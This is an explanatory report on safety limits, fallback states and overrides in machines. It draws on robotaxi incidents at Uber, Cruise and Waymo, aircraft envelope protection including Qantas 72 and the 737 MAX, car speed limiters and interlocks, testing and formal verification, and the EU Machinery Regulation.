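Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this delay action suppression and told investigators it wanted to avoid violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. If the permitted braking could still prevent a collision after that second, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed down gently, because Uber had not designed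 it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

The real fallback was therefore the operator in the driver's seat. But the car did not alert her when the one-second delay began. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and she spent most of the last six seconds looking down towards her phone. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking while Uber's software was driving.

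Going by the speeds in the report, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when action suppression began. Full braking at 7 metres per second squared from that moment would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 18 mph. With Uber's cap on how quickly braking could build up, the car would still have hit her at 30 mph or more. The cap, which makes sense for passengers' comfort, would have removed most of the benefit of braking in this emergency.

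Uber had some reason to fear false alarms. Its test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. Unnecessary hard braking would probably have caused more rear-end crashes. But the software could have braked moderately while it checked the hazard, which would have been less risky than doing nothing for a second.

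After the crash, Uber changed the software to brake as hard as permitted even when braking could not prevent a collision, and to keep a record of an object's movements when its classification changed. It also left the Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking on.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The car braked too late, hit her at about 19 mph, ran over her and stopped with her underneath.

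The car had come to a stable stop, but it began moving again about a twentieth of a second later. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software decided after a collision whether to stay put or pull over out of traffic, based on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It mistook this collision for a side impact and chose to pull over.

The car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Koopman reports that it might have continued for up to 100 feet if the software had not detected a wheel slipping, treated this as a fault and stopped the car. The software never detected that someone was underneath, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. Engineers Cruise hired to investigate found no hardware or software failure, so making the same parts more reliable would not have helped.

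Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the car was already pulling over. Koopman suspects that Cruise wanted its cars to move quickly because people had criticised its robotaxis for blocking streets. He recommends that after a collision a car wait briefly for remote help and not move until it has located every pedestrian, including anyone underneath it.

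The right length of wait depends on the road. A wait of several seconds inconveniences other drivers very little on a city street with a 25 mph limit, but on a motorway it exposes everyone in the car to a second crash.

Cruise updated the software on 950 cars and said a car with the update would have stayed still. It estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 cars had driven 30,000 miles a year, that would have meant one every four months to three and a half years. By then the company had stopped driverless operations. California had suspended its permits on 24 October, and Cruise acknowledges that one reason the state gave was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging.

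### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut, 2025

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote worker and waits for an answer before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes these requests as a precaution from the company's early days that had worked in smaller outages.

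Remote help failed because so many cars requested it at once. Suppose remote staff can answer 90 requests a minute and 100 arrive. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait more than three minutes. Each car is behaving cautiously, but together they block the streets. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, which remote help depends on.

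Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car needed outside help to proceed. Reports of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis seem to have confused stops with cars. Requests began to far exceed normal levels at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended service at about 5.55.

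According to the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

Waymo replies that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, that over 96% of the long stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and that ordinary congestion caused some of them. These are fair points about the average stop, but they don't address the city's concern about what a larger fleet would do after an earthquake, when ambulances and evacuation routes matter most.

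Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole area as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests. These changes should help in the next power cut, but not necessarily in some other event that disrupts hundreds of cars at once. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for Stanford CIS, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, which is hard to resolve if the system treats each car as independent. San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that companies test with the city and that become more demanding as fleets grow.

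### What the rules of 2026 require

The most detailed new rules come from the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle standards. The forum adopted them on 24 June, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), but the regulation on approving self-driving vehicles is not yet in force. Under a United Nations notice (2026), member countries have six months from 30 July to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do, and individual countries can still opt out.

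The regulation relies less on pass-or-fail tests than on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. UN News (2026) adds that manufacturers must have their safety management audited and monitor their vehicles after sale. The regulation also replaces the term "minimal risk" with the more modest "mitigated risk condition".

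According to proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the regulation specifies when a car must reach that condition, but not how or where. The car should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on, perhaps in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), from SAE, the engineers' association that wrote the industry's main definitions, says a car leaving its design domain must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules.

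This flexibility is sensible, because the Cruise car would have complied with a rule to always pull over, and the queued Waymo cars with a rule to always stop and wait. But the reporting duty has a gap. A second paper, SAE's *ADS* (2026), notes that makers must report a car that fails to reach the condition, but not one that reaches it in an unsafe place, a term the regulation does not define. Regulators could close the gap by listing places where a car should not stop if it can still move safely, such as level crossings, junctions and fire station exits, and requiring a report whenever a car does so.

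Fallback rules may not cover a vehicle that stops to wait for a remote worker. Most of the Waymo cars were pausing until someone told them to continue, rather than ending their trips. Rules should therefore treat any long wait in a traffic lane as a fallback, whatever the maker calls it.

In the European Union, fully driverless vehicles already need approval under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), last amended in March 2026.

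Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, but its main approval scheme depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to have the Act fully working in the second half of 2027. The Act's safety principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. When a car needs the person inside to take over, it must give them time to respond and be able to deal safely with the situation if they don't. The Act leaves the details of where and how the car should stop to the regulations.

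The United States has no federal standard for what a driverless car should do when it reaches a limit. NHTSA, the road safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes and can act on defects after they appear, as it did with Cruise. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the agency, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the federal government needs to regulate remote operations and ensure they have a backup. The American representative welcomed a parallel UN text meant for countries where makers certify their own vehicles, but it would bind US manufacturers only if NHTSA turned it into a domestic rule. The SELF DRIVE Act, as introduced in the House in early 2026, would require makers to prepare a safety case.

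### Questions for an assessor

An assessor reviewing a proposed safe state should ask for evidence and a workable test for each of the following points.

1. Where will the machine come to rest, and how long can it stay there? "Stopped" is not a sufficient answer for a car on a motorway or a drone with four minutes of battery.
2. Which parts must work for it to get there? The maker should go through the failures that trigger the fallback and name a state the machine can still reach after each one.
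3. Does anything delay or weaken the response in order to avoid false interventions? If so, the maker should show how much harm the delay could add when the hazard is real.
4. What makes the machine leave the safe state? After a collision, it should need positive evidence that moving is safe. Failing to detect a person is weak evidence when the sensors cannot see under the vehicle.
5. If the fallback depends on a person, how does that person find out, how long do they need, and what does the machine do if nobody answers?
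6. What happens if every machine in the fleet does this within the same hour, with the phone network down? The maker should give the number of requests its staff can handle and the number of stranded machines it can collect.
7. Whom does the safe state endanger? A stop that protects the passenger may hold up somebody else's ambulance, and the maker's figures may not count that person at all.

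## Deciding who may override a limit

Airbus normally enforces an aircraft's operating envelope with hard limits and Boeing with soft ones. When a pilot pulls the control stick fully back in an Airbus A320, the aircraft pulls up only as hard as its software allows. In a Boeing 777, the controls resist near the edge of the envelope, but a pilot can go past it by pulling with more force.

Both aircraft are fly-by-wire, so computers read the pilot's controls and send electrical signals to the surfaces that steer the aircraft. A designer can therefore choose how the computers respond to a dangerous command.

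### The case for each kind of limit

Airbus aircraft usually fly in "normal law", a mode in which computers stop the pilot from exceeding set values for speed, pitch, bank or load on the structure (Airbus, 2023). The computers also limit the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, because the wing stalls if this angle grows too large. These protections remain after any single failure but may be lost after several. According to Flight Deck Friend's *Boeing versus Airbus*, crews cannot choose to fly in the mode without protections.

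Flight Deck Friend quotes Boeing's principle that "the pilot is the final authority". On Boeing's fly-by-wire aircraft, according to the aviation magazine Airways, the pilot feels extra resistance and gets visual and spoken warnings near the edge of the flight envelope, but can push through the resistance in an emergency.

The main argument for a hard limit is that it lets a pilot react faster. A pilot who sees a hillside ahead can pull fully back at once, without feeling for the point at which the wing would stall. The main argument for a soft limit is that designers cannot foresee every emergency, and that a damaged aircraft is better than a crashed one. Aviation Today (1999) quotes Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot at a pilots' union, on the load limit of 2.5 g, or two and a half times the force of gravity. Rogers accepted that more than 3.8 g might damage the structure, but said the structure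 is "more severely compromised by terrain impact".

Rogers' point is sound, but only at high speed. The lift a wing can produce before it stalls grows with the square of the speed. An aircraft that stalls at 150 knots in level flight can't reach 2.5 g below about 237 knots, or 5 g below about 335 knots. At lower speeds, the stall limits the pull-up, and pulling past it makes the recovery worse. If its wings withstood the load, an aircraft recovering from a 20-degree dive at 335 knots would lose roughly 120 metres of height at 2.5 g and 45 metres at 5 g.

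Pilots who favour soft limits also cite a China Airlines 747 whose crew lost control over the Pacific in 1985 and pulled well over 2.5 g to recover. Envelope protection might have prevented the loss of control. The Airbus argument seems stronger for most emergencies, but it depends on the computers having accurate data.

### What accident records can and cannot show

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) puts the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents 91% lower for fly-by-wire jets with envelope protection than for the generation before them. Airbus aircraft made 79% of the newer generation's flights in 2025, but the group also includes the Boeing 777 and 787, so the figure is evidence for envelope protection in general, not for hard limits in particular. Newer aircraft differ from older ones in many other ways, and pilot training has changed.

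Comparing individual models does not settle the question either. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts hull losses, meaning aircraft destroyed or damaged beyond economic repair. The older A320 family has had 32, or about 0.17 per million departures. The Boeing 737NG, which is similar in size but not fly-by-wire, has had 23, or about 0.16. Hull losses include fires and runway accidents that no envelope limit would have prevented, so the similar rates do not show that hard limits achieve nothing.

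The closest comparison is between two large fly-by-wire jets, the Airbus A330 and the Boeing 777. The A330 has had six hull losses and the 777 has had four, with two fatal losses for each. With counts this low, one more accident could change the comparison. Both companies' statistics also exclude the June 2025 crash of an Air India 787, which killed 260 people, because the cause was still unclassified when they published.

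The FAA's 1996 report on cockpit automation, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems*, says that existing methods could not measure whether any particular accident prevention strategy worked. It recommends collecting data on accident precursors, such as errors and incidents. For envelope limits, regulators could record how often a hard limit blocks a command, how often pilots override a soft one, and whether they had a good reason.

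### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its computers pushed the nose down. *In-flight upset* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2011) traced the cause to false readings of the angle of attack.

The A330 has three units that supply this reading. The flight computers normally used the average of units 1 and 2, and compared all three for consistency. If unit 1 or 2 suddenly disagreed with the others, the computers kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the next reading without comparing it with the others. This worked for a single false spike, but not if another was present when the 1.2 seconds ended.

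On this flight, unit 1 was producing many spikes. In the investigators' reconstruction, a false reading of 50.6 degrees came at a moment when the computers averaged it with the correct 2.3 degrees from unit 2. The result, about 26 degrees, indicated an imminent stall. As designed, the stall protection moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose, by 4 degrees, and a function that counters unwanted pitching-up added 6 degrees.

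The captain pulled back immediately, but for about two seconds the aircraft did not respond. It lost 690 feet before returning to its altitude. Almost everyone who was not strapped in was thrown against the ceiling, and at least 119 people were hurt, 12 of them seriously. Less than three minutes later, the computers pushed the nose down again, though less sharply. The crew then received a message that the protections were lost, and the captain flew the aircraft by hand to Learmonth.

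An override would probably have prevented few of these injuries, because the false command lasted less than two seconds and the force that threw people upwards came almost at once. Airbus instead changed how the computers check their data. The new software has no 1.2-second hold, compares the three readings more thoroughly, and checks for oscillating readings. If it finds a problem, it ignores that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. Until the software was ready, crews had instructions to switch off a unit that behaved this way.

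The original design included a sensible precaution near the ground, where wrongly pushing the nose down would be most dangerous. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acted only if the high reading lasted two seconds, and the computers rejected any unit whose reading was wrong for more than one second. The ATSB found no other case in which false data from these units moved the elevators in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340.

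### The Boeing 737 MAX

Like the A330's envelope limits, the software involved in the 737 MAX crashes used angle of attack measurements and could push the nose down against the pilot's wishes, but it was not itself an envelope limit. The MAX's engines are larger than the 737NG's and mounted higher and farther forward, which made the control column feel lighter at high angles of attack than US rules allow. Boeing corrected this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail.

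FAA (2020) describes how the design failed. MCAS took its reading from a single sensor, and if that reading was falsely high, MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots could correct this with electric switches, but releasing the switches reset MCAS, which pushed again five seconds later. Each push moved the stabiliser further, regardless of its current position, until the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column.

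A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

AVweb's *Boeing Confirms 737 MAX Software Changes, Defends Design* reports that Boeing defended MCAS's use of one sensor by saying that a trained pilot could recover quickly using established procedures. But pilots' training did not explain MCAS before the first crash. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a plan to downplay the system and says Boeing rejected an indicator light for it. Flight data from the two crashes showed that neither crew could manage the stabiliser's movements together with the many warnings the bad sensor set off.

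A written procedure was not enough either. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to adopt a revised procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself, but the second crash happened four months later.

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors used | One | Two, with no MCAS action if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Pushes | Repeated after each pilot correction | One for each real or apparent rise in the angle |
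| Total effect | Could exceed what the control column could counter | Stops while the column alone can still control the aircraft |
| Warning that the sensors disagree | Worked only if the airline had bought an optional display | Standard on every aircraft |
| Training | Did not cover MCAS | Required for US airline pilots before they fly the aircraft |

Boeing also added a monitor that compares the two flight control computers and shuts down faulty stabiliser commands. Under a new FAA requirement, safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser system failure must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. This is a good test for any limit with an override. If the operator has only a few seconds to recognise a false intervention, find the right switch and use it, the override should not count as protection.

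### When false interventions outweigh the benefit

A simple calculation shows how much depends on false interventions. Suppose that a fleet without a limit would have ten accidents in a million hours. The limit prevents nine of them, but also intervenes falsely 100 times. The number of accidents it saves on balance is:

9 − 100 × the share of false interventions that cause an accident

The limit prevents nine accidents but also makes 100 false interventions. If 1% of those cause an accident, the net result is eight fewer accidents. If 10% do, the net result is one more accident. The limit breaks even at 9%.

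An override reduces the harm from false interventions, but people can also use it when the hazard is real. Suppose operators use it to avoid 80% of the accidents that false interventions would cause, but wrongly override the limit in two of the nine real emergencies. The limit then prevents only seven accidents.

| Share of false interventions that cause an accident | Saved without an override | Saved with an override |
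|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 6.8 |
| 2.5% | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 10% | −1 | 5 |

With these numbers, the override is worth having only if more than 2.5% of false interventions would cause an accident without it. Better sensors may reduce accidents more. If 10% of false interventions would cause an accident, cutting them from 100 to ten reduces accidents by eight without any override, while the override alone reduces them by five.

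The Airbus record seems to favour a hard limit by this measure. An override could have prevented at most one accident in 28 million hours, counting only those caused by false interventions like the one on Qantas 72. If pilots misused it in a real emergency more often than that, it would do more harm than good. The original MCAS was at the other extreme, because a single bad sensor could trigger it repeatedly, and each activation made the aircraft harder to control.

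A regulator will rarely know these numbers before a machine enters service, but it can require the maker to estimate them, including how often operators would wrongly override the limit, and to replace the estimates with measurements as the machine is used.

### Speed limiters and alcohol interlocks in cars

New cars in the European Union must have intelligent speed assistance, which uses a camera, a digital map or both to determine the speed limit and alerts a driver who exceeds it. The EU's General Safety Regulation requires that drivers be able to exceed the limit and switch the system off, but the system comes back on each time the car starts.

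This caution is reasonable because a hard limit could slow a car sharply in fast motorway traffic if its camera read a 30 mph sign on a side road. But in *What benefit does Intelligent Speed Adaptation deliver* (2012), Lai and Carsten found that drivers tended to override a soft limit on the roads where it was perhaps most needed, and that the drivers who stood to gain most from it were the most likely to override it. The limit still reduced speeding overall in the British trials they analysed.

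Several US states are therefore imposing stricter limiters on drivers with a record of dangerous speeding. These limiters use satellite positioning and a database of speed limits to keep the car from exceeding the limit. The usual alternative, suspending a licence, relies on the driver to obey. Fortune reports that Mari Leavitt, who sponsored Washington State's law, cites studies in which about three-quarters of people who lose their licences drive anyway.

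The District of Columbia passed the first such law in 2024. The main features of some later ones are:

- **Virginia**, since July 2026, covers drivers convicted of reckless driving at over 100 mph. Insurance Journal's *Virginia Bill Requires Speed Limiting Devices on Reckless Drivers’ Cars* (2025) says courts must order the limiter, while the trucking magazine Land Line says judges decide. Anyone who tampers with or bypasses it faces up to 12 months in jail, according to WTOP's *Virginia will be 1st state to order reckless drivers to install speed-limiting devices* (2025).
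- **Washington State** will require limiters from January 2029 for certain drivers with excessive speeding or reckless driving violations. Land Line reports that they will be able to override the device three times a month.
- **New York** will require one for drivers caught speeding 16 times in 12 months in New York City. The device stays in the car for at least a year, and longer for repeat offenders, according to Global NCAP's *New York mandates ISA for “super-speeders”*.

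The campaign group Families for Safe Streets counts six more states that passed laws or budget provisions in 2026, including Arizona and Georgia. It is too early to measure the laws' effects, since Virginia's has been in force for about five months and Washington's has not taken effect. IIHS's *Intelligent speed assistance in Washington* (2026) presents the approach as a response to drivers whose behaviour has not reliably changed after repeated enforcement. That is a reason to try the approach, but it does not yet show that it works.

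Alcohol interlocks have a longer record. The driver has to blow into the device, and the car will not start if the reading is above a set level. Many devices also require breath samples during the journey. If the driver fails one, the device records the failure and may sound the horn, but it does not stop the car in traffic.

In *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* (2011), Elder and colleagues reviewed studies of drivers who had been caught drink-driving. While the interlock was installed, re-arrest rates were typically about two-thirds lower than among comparison drivers. After the interlock was removed, the rates became similar. This suggests that the reduction came from the device itself rather than from more careful drivers choosing to have one. It also suggests that drivers learned little from using it, so a court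 should not expect the effect to outlast the order.

Both devices limit only the car, so a driver can get around them by borrowing another car or asking a sober friend to blow into the interlock. A hard limit imposed on one driver therefore still needs some human checking.

### Forms of override

A rule should allow **no override** when the person at the controls is unlikely to improve on the machine's response in the time available, or has shown that they will misuse an override. A ban on overrides suits a press guard or an alcohol interlock, where a false intervention usually causes only a delay. It also suits stall protection with reliable sensors. It is a poor choice if a false intervention can kill someone and nobody has measured how often one occurs.

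A rule can instead require **a second person** to approve the override, as when an aviation authority unlocks a drone zone or an officer authorises a police robot to fire. If an operator wrongly asks for an override in one case in 100, and the second person refuses nine in ten of these requests, a wrong override happens in one case in 1,000. The second person adds much less protection if they see only the operator's screen or approve requests out of habit. They also have to answer in time, so this kind of rule suits planned work better than an emergency in the air.

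A timed override keeps a temporary exception from becoming permanent. The rule should specify what happens when the time runs out, because a limit that returns abruptly can be dangerous. A car travelling at 80 mph when its override ends should slow gently, not brake hard. MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, shows the danger of restarting a limit without checking whether the sensor reading that triggered it was false. If the operator still has a good reason to override, they should be able to extend the override easily.

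**A logged override** leaves the decision with the operator but lets someone review it afterwards. Washington also allows drivers only three overrides a month, which gives them a reason to save overrides for emergencies but doesn't stop them from using all three to race. Logs also help identify bad limits. If many different drivers override a speed limiter on the same stretch of road, the limiter's map is probably wrong. The rule should assign someone to read the log.

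The limit can also **switch itself off when its sensors disagree**. Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong but not which one, so the redesigned MCAS stops acting when they disagree. With three sensors, the computers can usually reject the one that differs from the other two, but on Qantas 72 a mistake in the comparison still let false data through.

Losing a limit this way may add very little risk. Suppose each of two sensors fails once in 10,000 hours. They will disagree about 200 times in a million hours, and if the aircraft flies on for two hours each time, it will spend 400 hours, or 0.04% of its flying time, without the limit. A limit that prevents nine accidents in a million hours would prevent about 0.004 accidents in those 400 hours. Even if the sensor failure made an accident 50 times as likely, it would prevent only about 0.2.

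That calculation assumes that somebody can take over. Airline crews train for this, but Airbus is also trying to reduce how often they have to do it. Airbus (2023) says it has been upgrading the A320 and A330 since 2020 with an autopilot that can stay in control after some sensor failures. A drone flown by a learned controller needs a separate backup instead.

Whichever form a rule allows, operators need to know that the limit exists, what triggers it, how to recognise when it is acting and how to override it. The FAA's 1996 team reported that pilots often asked "Why did it do that?" about their automation, and recommended explicitly telling crews the manufacturer's design philosophy. Manufacturers should also test overrides with ordinary operators who don't expect a fault, because a test pilot who knows one is coming will find the switch much faster.

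## Checking that a limit holds and keeping it in force

Anyone can see whether a press has a guard, but nobody can see a speed limit in a robot's software. Suppose a warehouse robot must travel below 0.3 metres per second whenever a person is within two metres. Before concluding that a particular robot obeys this limit, an assessor needs:

1. A precise statement of the limit. The version above leaves out how soon the robot must slow down after a person comes within two metres, and whether the limit holds in the dark or on a wet floor.
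2. Evidence that the logic is right, so that correct sensor readings always lead to a low enough speed.
3. Evidence that the sensors and actuators work. The scanner has to detect someone crouching behind a trolley, and the brakes have to slow the robot when it carries its heaviest load.
4. Proof that the robot in the warehouse runs the version the assessor checked, with the same settings.

Strong evidence on one point cannot make up for missing evidence on another. For example, the design of the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian was wrong, even though no part had failed.

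### How much testing is enough

Testing is the most direct evidence because it exercises the sensors, software and brakes together. Take the pressurised tank, whose limit may fail on at most 0.002 of demands. If the true figure were exactly 0.002, the chance of passing n tests in a row would be 0.998ⁿ, which drops below 5% at about 1,500 tests. An assessor who sees 1,500 successes and no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the limit meets its target. More generally:

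failure-free tests needed ≈ 3 ÷ highest acceptable failure probability

The same rule works for failures per hour.

| Target | Evidence needed, with no failures | How long that could take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 per demand | 1,500 demands | Five days, at one test every five minutes |
| One failure in a million hours | 3 million hours | 100 machines running for 3.4 years |
| One failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 10,000 machines running for 34 years |

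If the limit fails once during testing, the number of tests needed rises from 1,500 to about 2,400. To be fairly sure of passing, a maker needs a limit that fails much less often than the target allows. A limit that fails once in 2,000 demands is four times as good as required, yet it has only a 47% chance of getting through 1,500 tests without a failure.

The arithmetic also assumes that the tests resemble the situations the machine will meet in use. If every test uses an adult walking upright down a bright aisle, 1,500 successes are little evidence that the limit will hold for a child on the floor. The result also applies only to the version tested. After a software update the count starts again, unless the maker can show that the update cannot affect the limit. This is a practical reason to keep the limit separate from a learned controller that changes every month.

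### A proved collision-avoidance system

A formal proof covers every case, including those no tester thought of, but it applies to a mathematical model of the machine rather than the machine itself. ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the FAA developed for airliners, is an example. It looks up the positions and speeds of two aircraft in a very large table and tells the pilot to climb, descend or do nothing.

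In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked out from the equations of motion when each instruction is safe, meaning that the aircraft would never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same moment. They checked the proof by computer and then compared the system's actual table of instructions with it.

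Suppose two airliners approach each other in level flight at the same height, and the system tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. If the pilot takes five seconds to react and then accelerates upward at a quarter of gravity, the aircraft gains 100 feet about 10.6 seconds after the instruction. The instruction is therefore safe if it comes at least 10.6 seconds before the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally.

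The comparison showed that the table's instruction conflicted with the proof in some situations, the kind of error that random testing can easily miss. But the proof assumed exact measurements, a pilot who obeys, and another aircraft that keeps a steady course and vertical speed. If the other aircraft in the example starts climbing at 300 feet per minute as the instruction sounds, the vertical gap after 10.6 seconds is about 47 feet instead of 100. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover this case. An assessor should ask for a list of the assumptions behind any proof, with a test or a monitor for each.

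### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case can combine both kinds of evidence. For the warehouse robot, the maker might prove that the software always commands a low enough speed, test the scanner and brakes, and record which software each robot runs. The maker then has to explain why this evidence, taken together, supports the claim that the robot is slow near people.

This flexibility suits new machines, for which no standard test exists, but it also lets people who write safety cases argue towards a conclusion they have already reached. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official report, found that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" had undermined the safety case, and that the people who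 wrote it had left more than 40% of the hazards open. A regulator that accepts safety cases should pay someone to try to refute them.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proof from single limits to everything an AI system does. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the actions meet the specification in that model. The guarantee may be a probability, such as a chance of harm below one in a million.

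For a drone near a closed zone, this approach resembles the monitors that aircraft engineers already use, and the world model has to include only speed, braking and wind. A household robot's world model would have to predict what a toddler will do next and how drinking bleach harms a person.

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has models of biology or human behaviour accurate enough to support strong guarantees. It is also impossible to measure the starting conditions of a real scene completely. Supporters of formal verification can answer that a model need not be exact if it allows for a wide enough range of outcomes. That works for braking distances, but a kitchen robot could make almost no movements if its model had to allow for everything a toddler might do.

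Dickson's objection therefore seems right for open-ended tasks but much weaker for limits on speed, force and position. An older objection, that proofs take too much expert labour, is getting weaker because AI can now write long proofs that a computer checks. The hard part is increasingly the world model and the specification.

ARIA, a British government research agency, has backed this approach with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Its published work seems to consist mainly of mathematics and tools for building models and checking proofs. It does not seem to have produced a guarantee for a machine working among the public, so a regulator cannot yet demand one.

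### The EU Machinery Regulation

The closest existing law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. It excludes weapons, aircraft, most road vehicles and machinery designed specifically for military or police use, so it matters most for robots in factories, warehouses and services. It partly addresses each of the four kinds of evidence.

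| What an assessor needs | What the Regulation requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A precise statement | The maker sets the limits of safety functions in its risk assessment | How narrowly to define them |
| Correct logic | Faults and errors in the control logic must not create hazards, and learning must not alter safety settings dangerously | The method of proof and the failure rate |
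| Working sensors and actuators | Users must be able to test the safety functions, with any special equipment supplied | How often to test |
| The checked version | The machine identifies its safety software and collects evidence of any change to it | What counts as adequate protection |

A self-evolving machine must stay within its "defined task and movement space", and an assessor can check the movement space by measuring it. The task is harder to check, because a maker that defines it as "general household assistance" rules out almost nothing. A stricter rule would also require makers to list prohibited actions, specifically enough that a tester can set up a test for each one.

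Under the Regulation, every machine must log interventions and new versions of its safety software, and keep the log for five years after each upload. A self-evolving machine whose safety function relies on software must also record data about its safety decisions and keep them for one year. Both records are only for showing a national authority that the machine complies, when the authority makes a reasoned request.

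That purpose is too narrow. Ståhl and Romani want a safety representative to be able to find out whether an accident came from the sensors, the training data or the AI system itself. The logging provisions give the representative no right to see the data, and keeping the logs for a year may not be long enough if an injured worker sues later.

The requirements are binding, but if the state of the art does not allow a maker to meet an objective, the machine need only come as close to it as possible. For learned components, makers and assessors could disagree for years about how close that is.

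Some learned safety components also need approval from a notified body, an outside organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess products. According to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), when a machine has such a system built in, the notified body assesses only that system, and its certificate lasts at most five years. If a robot detects people with a learned camera system, for example, the robot's maker is still responsible for checking that the detector reacts fast enough for the robot's brakes.

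### What counts as "self-evolving"

Outside approval is required for safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Most models in safety equipment probably stop learning before sale, and lawyers and testing companies disagree about whether the requirement covers them.

The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) reads the phrase narrowly, as excluding a fully trained system that can no longer learn. Intertek (2025), a testing company, reads it broadly, arguing that the unpredictability that worries regulators comes from training, whether or not the system keeps learning after sale, and that most components based on machine learning will probably be covered. Intertek would gain business if regulators agreed.

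Two nearly identical detectors could face different checks if one is built into the forklift that brakes for pedestrians and the other is sold separately. If the built-in detector no longer learns, a notified body must assess it under the broad reading, but the maker can assess it under the narrow one. The separate detector is on another list, of devices that detect people. Makers of those devices can assess their own products only if they fully apply official standards covering all the relevant requirements. Otherwise a notified body is obligatory, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

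The Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation, which should help but will not be binding. In April, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) noted a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the drafters had not fully approved the part on these functions by the autumn, although the expert group endorsed a chapter on tampering on 5 November.

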